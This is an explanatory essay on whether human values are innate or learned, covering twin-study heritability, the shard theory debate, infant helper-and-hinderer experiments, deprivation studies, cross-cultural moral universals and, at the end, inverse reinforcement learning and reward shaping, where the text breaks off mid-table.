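*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. He says political values are similarly heritable, at about 40 per cent, and that researchers have also found genetic influence on religiosity, food preferences, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty. The home that siblings share usually matters much less, although if shard theory is right, it supplies many of the experiences that should build their values.

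Miller also argues that genetic influence often grows with age. If genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and Miller cites a similar trend for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. Some heritable values, such as preferences about partners, don't appear until puberty or later.

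Genetic differences affect the structure and connections of the whole cortex. Miller thinks this contradicts the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random. Steven Byrnes replied that the assumption concerns only local connections, so it is compatible with genetic differences in the large-scale layout.

Finally, Miller thinks that Alex Turner's inaccessibility argument would also rule out spines and retinas. The genome has no access to the finished organs either, yet it builds them, because selection keeps whichever variants happen to build better ones. This misses Turner's point, because a circuit for fearing death would have to locate a concept that the person learns years later, and building a spine doesn't involve that problem. The twin evidence is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that genes influence values whatever the mechanism.

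### How twin studies work

Identical twins share almost all their DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes.

The standard model divides the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A is the genetic part. C is the part that comes from the *shared environment*, meaning surroundings that make twins alike. E is everything else, including separate friends, accidents, luck and errors in measurement. The correlations between twins are then

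r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they value tradition, and find that the answers correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins.

- A = 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40
- C = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10
- E = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

The heritability is therefore 0.40, the shared environment accounts for 0.10, and half of the variation has some other source.

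These figures assume, among other things, that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins, except where their own genes make them so. As Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, if strong-willed children provoke strict parenting, identical twins will get more similar parenting because they have similar temperaments, and its effects count as genetic. The assumption fails if people treat identical twins more alike because they are identical, or if the twins copy each other. Studies of parents who are wrong about which kind of twins they have suggest that parental treatment isn't a large problem.

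Twins' influence on each other may be a larger one. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the part of people's pay that depends on which firm employs them. That part looked substantially heritable, but much less so once they left out twins who worked at the same firm.

The simple model also assumes that couples don't resemble each other in the trait, but in politics they clearly do. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. Similar parents pass on similar genetic variants, so their fraternal twins are genetically more alike than the model assumes. The model's estimate of the home's effect then includes some of the genetic influence.

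Another assumption is that the effects of different genes add up. If some variants matter only in combination, fraternal twins will often not share the whole combination, and the model will overstate the influence of genes and understate that of the shared environment.

The same correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 can therefore mean different things, as these invented cases show:

| What is really the case | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
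|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model is right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Couples are alike, so fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant variants | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Combinations of genes account for 0.20 of the variation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Copying adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation | 0.30 | 0.15, plus the 0.05 from copying | 0.50 |

Byrnes agrees with the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer that nobody should obsess over the second decimal place of a heritability estimate, and these cases suggest that the first decimal place is unreliable too. But adoption studies, which rely on different assumptions, also tend to find that the home has little effect on adult personality. Most compare ordinary homes in rich countries, so they can't show that severe poverty or abuse has no lasting effect.

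### Values, politics and morals

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values along two dimensions. One runs from *self-transcendence* (concern for others) to *self-enhancement* (concern for one's own success and power). The other runs from *conservation*, which includes tradition and security, to *openness to change*. Nora is probably closer to the conservation end than her sister.

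Knafo and Spinath (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, asked 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 about these values. Heritability was 0.49 for the first dimension and 0.34 for the second, and the rest of the variation came from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied 399 pairs of the same age and their parents. Children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, but the largest source of differences was experience that family members don't share.

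Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the shared environment generally had a weaker effect. The lower end of this range is probably too high, because it leaves out estimates that were too small or too uncertain to be significant.

Heritability estimates for political conservatism are also fairly high. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* gives 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia, and 0.56 from a study of twins who grew up apart. The last figure is useful because those twins had less opportunity to copy each other. Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies and found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question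 that used the words "Left–Right".

The evidence on age is less consistent than Miller suggests. In one older study, genes made no detectable difference to conservatism before age 20 but a clear difference afterwards. Kandler, Instinske and Bell looked for a similar rise in genetic influence among 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured *right-wing authoritarianism*, a preference for obedience, convention and security, and *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Earlier studies had put the genetic share at 30 to 50 per cent for authoritarianism and about 30 per cent for social dominance.

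The genetic share didn't rise significantly with age for either attitude. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that only the twins shared did grow. These surroundings might include common friends. Each questionnaire had only four items, so the researchers could have missed a small genetic rise.

Researchers disagree about whether moral foundations are heritable. These are a handful of concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, that one theory holds to be the innate basis of moral judgement. Smith and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that they are heritable, and found that people's scores changed a good deal over time. Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed data from about 2,000 people and found heritabilities of 49 per cent for concerns about individuals and 66 per cent for concerns about the group. Their method removes measurement error. Removing it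 raises heritability estimates, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The home has a stronger effect on which groups people belong to. Byrnes cites studies in which the shared environment strongly affected people's political party and religious denomination, but not their general ideology. A girl from a Catholic family will probably still call herself Catholic as an adult, though her genes may have more influence on how devout she is. People's ideology also changes after childhood, and *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) attributes these changes to the environment.

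### Estimates from DNA

Researchers use twin studies to infer genetic influence without examining any genes. When they compare people's DNA directly, they get much lower estimates. In twin and family studies, the heritability of personality traits is about 40 per cent, but *Personality Genomics* reports that common genetic variants explain 5 to 15 per cent of the variation, with a median of about 10.

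Some gap is expected, because the DNA estimates leave out most rare variants and any effects of combinations of variants. Byrnes thinks these combinations explain most of the gap for personality. *We still do not understand family resemblance* gives two plausible reasons why identical twins are more alike than we would expect from the similarity of other relatives, and both may well be true. One is the effects of combinations. The other is that identical twins copy each other or have unusually similar surroundings, in which case twin studies overstate heritability.

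DNA studies can also mislead, because families differ in wealth and culture as well as in genes. Comparing siblings avoids this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants each child inherits. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, tested scores that add up the small effects of many variants. The scores lost about half their predictive power for intelligence and education in comparisons between siblings.

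Personality seems to be different. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (2025) used data on up to 1.14 million people, with a separate within-family sample of 51,000, and found little sign that family background distorted its results. Neither study measured values directly, so it isn't clear which pattern values would follow.

*Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which Rafael Ahlskog compared fraternal twins who had different genetic scores for cognitive performance. On average, the score had no effect on their economic views, but a higher score led to more left-wing views in poorer families and more right-wing views in affluent ones. Ahlskog's explanation is that people with higher scores found it easier to work out which policies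 suited the class they grew up in. Even if he is wrong, genetic variants can hardly specify an opinion about taxes when the direction of their effect depends on family background.

### Fingers and earrings

A trait can be heritable without being innate, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two. Having five fingers on each hand is innate in almost any sense of the word, but it is barely heritable, because most people with fewer fingers lost them in accidents. The philosopher Ned Block gives an example of the reverse. When only women wore earrings in the United States, wearing them was a cultural custom, but it was highly heritable because it correlated closely with having two X chromosomes. Once men began wearing earrings too, the heritability fell without any change in anyone's genes.

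Heritability also depends on how much people's environments differ. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units to the variation in a value and environmental differences contribute 6. The heritability is 4/10 = 0.40. If children's upbringings then become more alike and the environmental part shrinks to 2, the heritability rises to 4/6 ≈ 0.67, although genes have the same effect as before. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers are measuring more and more accurately.

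For the same reason, a twin study in one country can't detect the effect of anything that everyone there experiences. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in 1996 to more than two thirds in the 2020s, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Yet differences of opinion about it could have been equally heritable at both times. A low figure for the shared environment therefore doesn't show that culture has little influence on values. Twin studies also can't reveal much about values that everyone holds equally strongly, because there is no variation to divide between genes and environment.

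### How learned values can be heritable

Turner had already answered an objection like Miller's by pointing out that mathematical skill is heritable too. Our distant ancestors did no algebra, so selection can't have written algebra into the genome. Genetic differences might instead affect how fast certain parts of the cortex learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. Turner expects similar explanations for heritable biases. Quintin Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He saw no conflict with shard theory, which is mostly about how genes influence them and rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

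Byrnes gives more weight to differences in innate rewards. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people keep learning throughout life and gradually settle into the ways of living that their own reward functions favour. Suppose the anniversary dinner offers 4 units of company and 1 of novelty, while a trip abroad offers 1 of company and 4 of novelty. Nora's innate circuitry gives company a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of 0.5, while her sister's gives company 0.5 and novelty 1.

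- Nora gets 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 from the dinner and 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 from the trip.
- Her sister gets 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3 from the dinner and 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 4.5 from the trip.

The sisters will learn opposite preferences, though neither genome contains anything about anniversaries or travel.

This would also explain why parents have so little lasting influence. They can praise obedience a few times a day, but they can't see what their child is thinking. If she enjoys defiant thoughts, she gets a reward every time she has one. Heritability could rise with age because adults have come across more ideas and ways of living than children. A girl whose temperament would make authoritarian politics attractive can't adopt them until she has heard of them. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of innate reward would make such politics attractive.

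Genes can also influence values without changing rewards or how people learn. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that someone who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may become more anxious through ordinary learning.

Heritability is therefore compatible with learned values, but the twin evidence counts against one version of shard theory. If the shards that form in childhood usually protected themselves for life, a shared upbringing in which parents rewarded the same things should keep siblings alike as adults, yet mostly it doesn't. Byrnes accepts that some things get stuck in childhood, such as accents and certain phobias, but thinks they are exceptions. The large share of variation that neither genes nor the home explains would fit a theory in which a chance friendship or job changes what people value. However, that share also includes measurement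 error, so its size is weak evidence for any such theory.

The data rule out a blank slate, if that means that everyone starts with the same drives and the same way of learning, and differs only because of upbringing. They can't show whether genes specify a heritable value, adjust the strength of a drive or affect how a person learns. According to Kandler and colleagues, earlier studies found that authoritarianism and social dominance share much of their genetic influence but little of their environmental influence. We would expect this if genes affected something broader, such as sensitivity to threat, and experience turned it into particular opinions, but a genome that specified a broad political outlook could also produce it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to trace how particular genetic variants change the brain and how those changes affect learning and reward.

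## Evidence from infants, deprivation and different cultures

Twin studies can't detect an innate value that everyone holds. Yet if evolution built any values into people, the shared ones are the best candidates. People nearly everywhere look after their children, return favours and object to cheats. *Moral nativism* is the view that people are born with part of their morality, or at least with a strong readiness to develop it. Researchers have tested this idea by studying babies too young for moral lessons, monkeys and children who were deprived of normal care, and societies with very different ways of life.

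### Prepared intuitions and moral grammar

*Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) contrasts two explanations of why societies have similar morals. One is that all societies face the same problems, such as raising children and settling disputes, and have often found similar solutions. The other, the nativist explanation, is that evolution built knowledge about harm, fairness and authority into the mind, so any child with a reasonable upbringing will develop it even if no adult teaches it.

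Haidt and Joseph themselves propose that people are born ready to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at four patterns in social life: suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Each culture then builds its own virtues on these feelings. For example, two societies might share a readiness to feel disgust, but one might turn it into rules about pork and the other into rules about sex. The feelings can also spread beyond the cases they evolved for. Compassion presumably evolved because it made parents care for their own children, but a baby seal triggers it too. On this account, virtues are learned values built on innate drives with fairly crude triggers.

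The legal scholar John Mikhail makes a stronger claim in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). He thinks children master moral rules that nobody explains to them and that most adults couldn't state, as the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued they do with rules of grammar. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path, even though either act would kill one person and save five.

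Mikhail explains the difference with two rules from law. One forbids intentional battery, which is deliberate harmful contact without consent. The other is the *principle of double effect*, which can permit a harm that is a side effect of doing something good, but not a harm that is the means of doing it. Harming the man on the footbridge is a means, because the plan works only if the train hits him. People's judgements follow these rules, though few people can state them. Young children also make some of the distinctions found in law, such as treating intentional harm as worse than an accident with the same result. Mikhail argues that what children see and hear is too limited for them to have learned all this, an argument he calls the *poverty of the moral stimulus*. He claims only "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

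The weak point is the assumption about what children could learn. Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rational learners and moral rules*, showed how a child could pick up a subtle distinction from a few examples. Say the child is choosing between a narrow rule, "don't hurt people", and a wide one, "don't hurt people or let them get hurt". The narrow rule forbids N kinds of behaviour and the wide one forbids 2N. If the examples she hears are a random sample of what the true rule forbids, any particular example of hurting is half as likely under the wide rule. After n examples, all of them about hurting, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

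(1/N)ⁿ ÷ (1/2N)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

After five examples the odds are 32 to 1, though no adult has mentioned the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. So a subtle moral rule needn't be innate just because nobody teaches it explicitly. But the child must have thought of both rules to compare them, and for that it still needs innate concepts such as intention.

### Morality as a by-product

In *Is morality innate*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2007) says he thinks morality is not innate, though he acknowledges that the opposite view dates back to ancient times and is still popular among researchers. He objects that the supposedly universal moral rules are either very vague or not universal. Every society limits violence among its own members, but many have admired violence against outsiders, and Roman crowds watched it for fun. A society with no limits on violence would soon have collapsed, so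 we would expect surviving societies to have some limits whether or not these are innate.

Prinz also thinks children get plenty of moral instruction. Parents constantly punish them, withdraw affection and point out how other children feel. This instruction, together with ordinary emotions, memory and imitation, could be enough to produce moral rules, which would make morality a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons.

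An innate aversion differs from a moral rule, since someone can find the thought of sex with a sibling disgusting without believing that other people's incest is wrong. But Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported in 2003 that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the other sex condemned incest between other people more strongly. Time spent living with a sibling is probably a cue for the innate aversion, and it also predicts this moral judgement, although most societies teach the judgement anyway.

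Prinz agrees with Haidt and Joseph that some emotions are innate and that virtues vary across cultures. They disagree about whether evolution tuned any of those emotions to specifically moral patterns, such as one person cheating another. Studying babies seemed to be a way to find out.

### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. Once the babies were used to the scenes, they could reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Babies had no such preference when the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself.

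The babies gained nothing from the help, so they seemed to be judging how others behaved. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), Kiley Hamlin argued that people have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains what they learn later. If Hamlin is right, this core would be much closer to an innate value than anything in Haidt and Joseph's account.

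Other researchers soon proposed a simpler explanation, that babies may just like bouncing, because the climber in the original experiment bounced when it reached the top. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, after the hindering, and babies then preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that it matters whether the climber looks towards the top, because otherwise babies can't tell what it is trying to do. In Hamlin's new experiments, babies chose the helper when the climber kept its gaze uphill, and bouncing didn't account for their choices.

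Attempts to repeat the basic finding had mixed results. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to reproduce a related experiment in which one puppet helps another to open a box. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the hill experiment, carried out with detailed advice from Hamlin. Margoni and Surian combined the studies available in 2018 and found that roughly two in three babies preferred the helper, though the results varied a good deal between laboratories.

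The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment. Lucca and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents and obtained usable data from 567. Every laboratory showed the same videos of the hill. About half of the babies saw a climber, and the rest saw an inanimate object that characters pushed up or down.

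| Study | Age in months | Babies who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, hill | 6 and 10 | 93% |
| Hamlin and Wynn (2011), box | 9 | 75% |
| Salvadori and colleagues, box, first attempt | 9 | 62.5% |
| Salvadori and colleagues, box, second attempt | 9 | 50% |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, hill | 14 to 16 | 50% |
| Lucca and colleagues, hill | 5.5 to 10.5 | 49% |

In the version with the inanimate object, 56 per cent of the babies chose the character that pushed upwards, which isn't significantly different from chance or from the 49 per cent in the climber version. About 300 babies watched the climber, which gives a margin of error of around six percentage points either way, so the 49 per cent is hard to reconcile with a true preference of two in three, at least for these videos.

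Hamlin helped run the replication and is one of its authors. Michael Frank, another author, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the original finding may have been a false positive, but that the replication's videos may also have been unsuitable, perhaps because they were too fast. The replication tested a thousand babies with only one set of videos, and there are many other ways to show helping. Frank notes that the choice of procedure has made a large difference in other multi-laboratory studies, while the choice of population has usually mattered less. On this view, even if the effect is real, researchers don't know how to produce it reliably.

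That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it fits poorly with the idea of a moral core. Real helping varies in speed and style, so a preference that disappears when a film runs slightly too fast would be of little use to a baby. According to the notes for It's Innate's podcast interview *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online, and the hosts discussed whether the whole field has this problem.

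### Five days old

Hamlin has also worked with much younger babies. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested newborns, on average five days old, in a hospital in Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen showing two looping cartoons of faceless grey balls side by side. In one, a ball tried and failed to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it up. In the other, another ball pushed it down.

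The newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering film for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping film. A second group of 18 watched similar films in which the ball on the slope never moved by itself, and showed no significant preference. If anything, they looked longer at the downward push, so upward movement alone didn't attract them. A later group of 18 watched the original helping and hindering films, and 14 of them looked longer at the helping film. In a simpler experiment, another 14 out of 18 looked longer at a ball approaching another ball than at one backing away.

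Nobody could plausibly have taught these babies about slopes. Hamlin told UBC Psychology's news page, in *Kindness counts*, that they have "almost no experience with the social world". Before birth, babies can learn sounds and flavours but not what helping looks like.

But the groups were small, and the replication had no comparison group because Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns before testing one. Newborns can also look longer at something without liking it. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether the babies responded to anything moral. In the helping film, the two balls end up moving in the direction the first had been heading, so a newborn could look longer at it just from favouring things that move together. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the visual system may pick out such patterns without any reasoning about goals.

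If the finding holds up, it is evidence for an innate bias in attention, like newborns' interest in face-like patterns. Such a bias could be a useful proxy, since a baby that watches friendly interactions will learn about the people most likely to look after it. For this to be an innate value, the babies would also have to want helping to happen, and to recognise it in forms that don't look like one ball following another up a slope. It is also odd that five-day-olds succeeded where about 300 older babies failed, although the older babies had to reach for a character and the newborns only had to look.

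### Monkeys and cloth mothers

Experiments on very young babies limit how much the babies could have learned. Researchers can also remove the normal input for longer and see whether a drive survives, as the psychologist Harry Harlow did with rhesus monkeys in the 1950s. Many psychologists then believed that babies love their mothers because mothers supply milk. Harlow separated newborn monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For half of the monkeys, only the wire mother provided milk.

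Both groups spent most of the day clinging to the cloth mother. Those fed by the wire mother went to it for milk and then returned to the cloth one. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother, and with her nearby some became bold enough to investigate it. Soft contact was therefore rewarding even when it had no connection to food, which is strong evidence for an innate drive. Like the mice that entered a cloth tunnel, the monkeys accepted a very crude substitute.

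The infant monkeys were born wanting something soft to hold, but they learned from experience what a mother looks like. Harlow and Stephen Suomi described in 1970 how the first cloth mother had only a blank wooden ball for a head, because the baby arrived before anyone had made a face. Months later the researchers gave this monkey cloth mothers with painted faces, and it kept turning the heads round to look at the blank side.

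Cloth mothers weren't enough for normal development. Many female monkeys raised without real mothers later ignored or attacked their own first babies, who kept trying to cling to them. Harlow's group also raised monkeys in total isolation. Those isolated for three months were badly frightened at first but recovered. Those isolated for six months rocked, clutched themselves and could hardly play, and those isolated for a year were worse.

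In 1971 Harlow and Suomi showed that these effects, which had for some time looked permanent, could be largely reversed. They took monkeys that had spent six months in isolation and put them with normal three-month-old monkeys. The younger monkeys clung to them instead of attacking, and within weeks the isolated monkeys began to cling back and play. After about six months their behaviour was close to normal. Their drive for contact had apparently survived the isolation, and the skills that normally grow from it could still develop with a gentle enough companion.

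### Children in Bucharest

Nobody could ethically repeat this with children, but the Romanian government had already placed tens of thousands of them in institutions. In 2000 Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 institutionalised children aged between 6 and 31 months. They assigned half at random to foster families and left the other half in ordinary state care. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the project recruited and paid the families itself. If the families had chosen the children themselves, they might have picked healthy and sociable ones, which would have biased the comparison.

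Before the move, the children had food, shelter and many different carers, but rarely one who stayed. Zeanah and colleagues (2005) watched how each child behaved with a favourite carer. Observers rated all the comparison children, who lived with their own families, as having a fully developed attachment, compared with only about 3 per cent of the institutionalised children. Regular feeding is evidently not enough to make a child attached to somebody.

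At three and a half, 49 per cent of the foster children were securely attached to their carer, compared with 18 per cent of those assigned to remain in state care and 65 per cent of children who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to foster care before the age of two were more likely to become securely attached. Signs of emotional withdrawal, such as not seeking comfort when upset, faded quickly after the move. So the need for attachment, or at least the capacity for it, survived a long period without the usual care.

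The children's preference for particular people recovered less well. Many stayed unusually friendly to strangers, and some would walk off with one who came to the door. This fits an account in which the drive for company is innate but children have to learn whom to seek it from, and learn this most easily in their first two years. Nora learned it by having the same few people around her every day.

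Other outcomes also recovered unevenly. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the state-care group, but 109 among children who had always lived with families. Foster care reduced anxiety and depression but made no clear difference to attention problems. These comparisons probably understate the benefit of foster care, because the researchers kept children in their original groups for the analysis even though many assigned to state care later moved to families.

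The Bucharest results can't prove that attachment is innate, since a child could in principle learn to value a foster mother because she brings comfort. But together with Harlow's experiments, they make a purely learned account hard to defend and support an innate drive to be close to someone. Nora would value her grandfather in particular because of that drive and her circumstances.

### Why universal values can still be learned

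Cross-cultural studies can show what stays the same when ways of life differ, but they can't remove a normal input. A value that people hold everywhere may still be learned, just as people everywhere learn that water quenches thirst.

A simple rule of probability shows how much universality is worth as evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(universal, if innate) ÷ P(universal, if learned)

Suppose an innate value has a 0.9 probability of appearing in every society. If the value also helps to solve a problem that every society has, learning might well make it universal too, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. Finding the value in every society would then be only about 1.1 times as likely if it is innate as if it is learned (0.9 ÷ 0.8), which is very weak evidence that it is innate. If the value solves no common problem, learning might make it universal with a probability of only 0.05, and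 the ratio would be 18.

Variation across cultures is equally weak evidence against innateness, because two cultures can build opposite rules on the same drive, as in Haidt and Joseph's account of purity.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven things:

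- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess

They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages on these behaviours and recorded whether people there considered each one good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could win admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of them. Even this could count as approval of bravery.

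The agreement is remarkable, though the method made it easier to find. The researchers searched passages about morality for cooperative behaviour, so they could show that people approve of cooperation but not that morality consists of little else. Most societies had no recorded judgement on at least some of the seven kinds of cooperation, which may mean only that the anthropologist didn't write about them. *Moral Universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each kind. It again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words covers far more text than reading does, but it is a cruder measure of what people approve of.

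Similar learning could make these seven behaviours universal. A group whose members never returned favours or respected property would have constant trouble, and its neighbours or children would notice and could learn from it. "Helping relatives" probably also has an innate drive behind it, given the evidence on siblings and attachment. The survey alone gives no reason to attribute "respecting what others already possess" to an innate drive rather than to a lesson that every society has learned.

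### A common structure with different priorities

The twin studies in the previous section used the work of Shalom Schwartz, who looks for a different kind of universal. His questionnaires ask people how important various aims are to them, and he groups the aims into ten broad values that form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to matter to the same people, while opposite values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend not to. A similar circle has appeared in samples from more than 80 countries.

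People's priorities among the values on the circle vary between countries, and vary more within them. Average priorities are still fairly similar across countries. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that in most countries people rank caring for those close to them at or near the top, and power at or near the bottom. Power may rank low partly because people are reluctant to tell a researcher that they want it.

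Schwartz's circle of values could arise without innate values. Someone who spends an evening outdoing a colleague can't spend it helping him, and Nora's sister misses the family dinner if she spends that week abroad. Anyone who pursues both aims will discover that they conflict. Schwartz's explanation is that all people have bodily needs, have to coordinate with others and live in groups that have to survive. That is partly a claim about innate drives and partly about similar circumstances, and the questionnaires can't separate the two.

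### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Questionnaires measure what people say, so for *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies divide real money. They mainly used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player receives a sum, often worth a day's wages or more, and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, would offer as little as possible.

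No society behaved that way consistently, but offers varied much more than among the university students economists usually test, who tend to offer 40 to 50 per cent. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average and almost never rejected low offers. The Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia and have detailed rules for sharing the catch, offered well over half. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often rejected even offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation, and the players seem to have brought this expectation to the game.

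A generous offer can come from self-interest rather than a sense of fairness. If half of all second players refuse 20 out of 100, a first player who offers 20 earns 80 × 0.5 = 40 on average. If everyone accepts 50, a first player who offers 50 earns 50, so a selfish player should split the money equally. Where 95 per cent accept 20, offering 20 earns the first player 76 on average and is the better choice. Part of the variation in offers may therefore reflect what people knew about which offers their neighbours would accept.

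Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where making a living required more cooperation, but an individual's own wealth, age or sex didn't consistently predict their offer. This is strong evidence that people learn the local standard of fairness. The refusals may have an innate cause, perhaps anger at being treated badly, but what counts as bad treatment depends on the society.

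A later study of children makes this division clearer. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept a split of sweets or leave both children with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to refuse splits that gave them less than their partner, though the age at which this began varied by society. Older children also refused splits that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

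Disliking a smaller share may be an innate drive, or a reaction that nearly every upbringing produces. It doesn't require a concern for fairness, since a child can resent seeing someone else get more. Refusing a larger share is much closer to valuing fairness for its own sake. The child gives up sweets by refusing, and this behavior appears later. Whether it appears at all seems to depend on where the child grows up.

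## Identifying innate rewards from behaviour and from the brain

Anyone trying to recover human values from innate rewards needs a list of those rewards, and must decide whether it includes, for example, children's dislike of getting a smaller share. They can infer the rewards from people's behaviour or look for the brain circuits that produce them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted machines to learn skills from demonstrations, and they also thought the method might reveal what reward a natural system is optimising.

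Ng and Russell found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, if every action earned Nora the same reward, anything she did would be optimal, so that reward function fits any behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the function that rewards every action equally, but it's no reason to think the chosen function is the true one.

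The ambiguity remains even without the trivial answers. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Give each situation *s* any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Each potential counts once when the agent arrives and is subtracted again when it leaves, so along any path they all cancel except the potential of the starting point. The total changes by −Φ(start) whatever the agent does. This is called *shaping* the reward.

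Suppose Nora is in the garden one evening. She can go to the kitchen or straight to bed, and in the kitchen she can eat some stew or leave it. The evening ends when she goes to bed. Let γ be 0.9 and let the potentials be 2 for the garden, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for bed.

| Move | Stew rule | Change from shaping | Kitchen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Garden to bed | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
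| Eat, then bed | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Bed without eating | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

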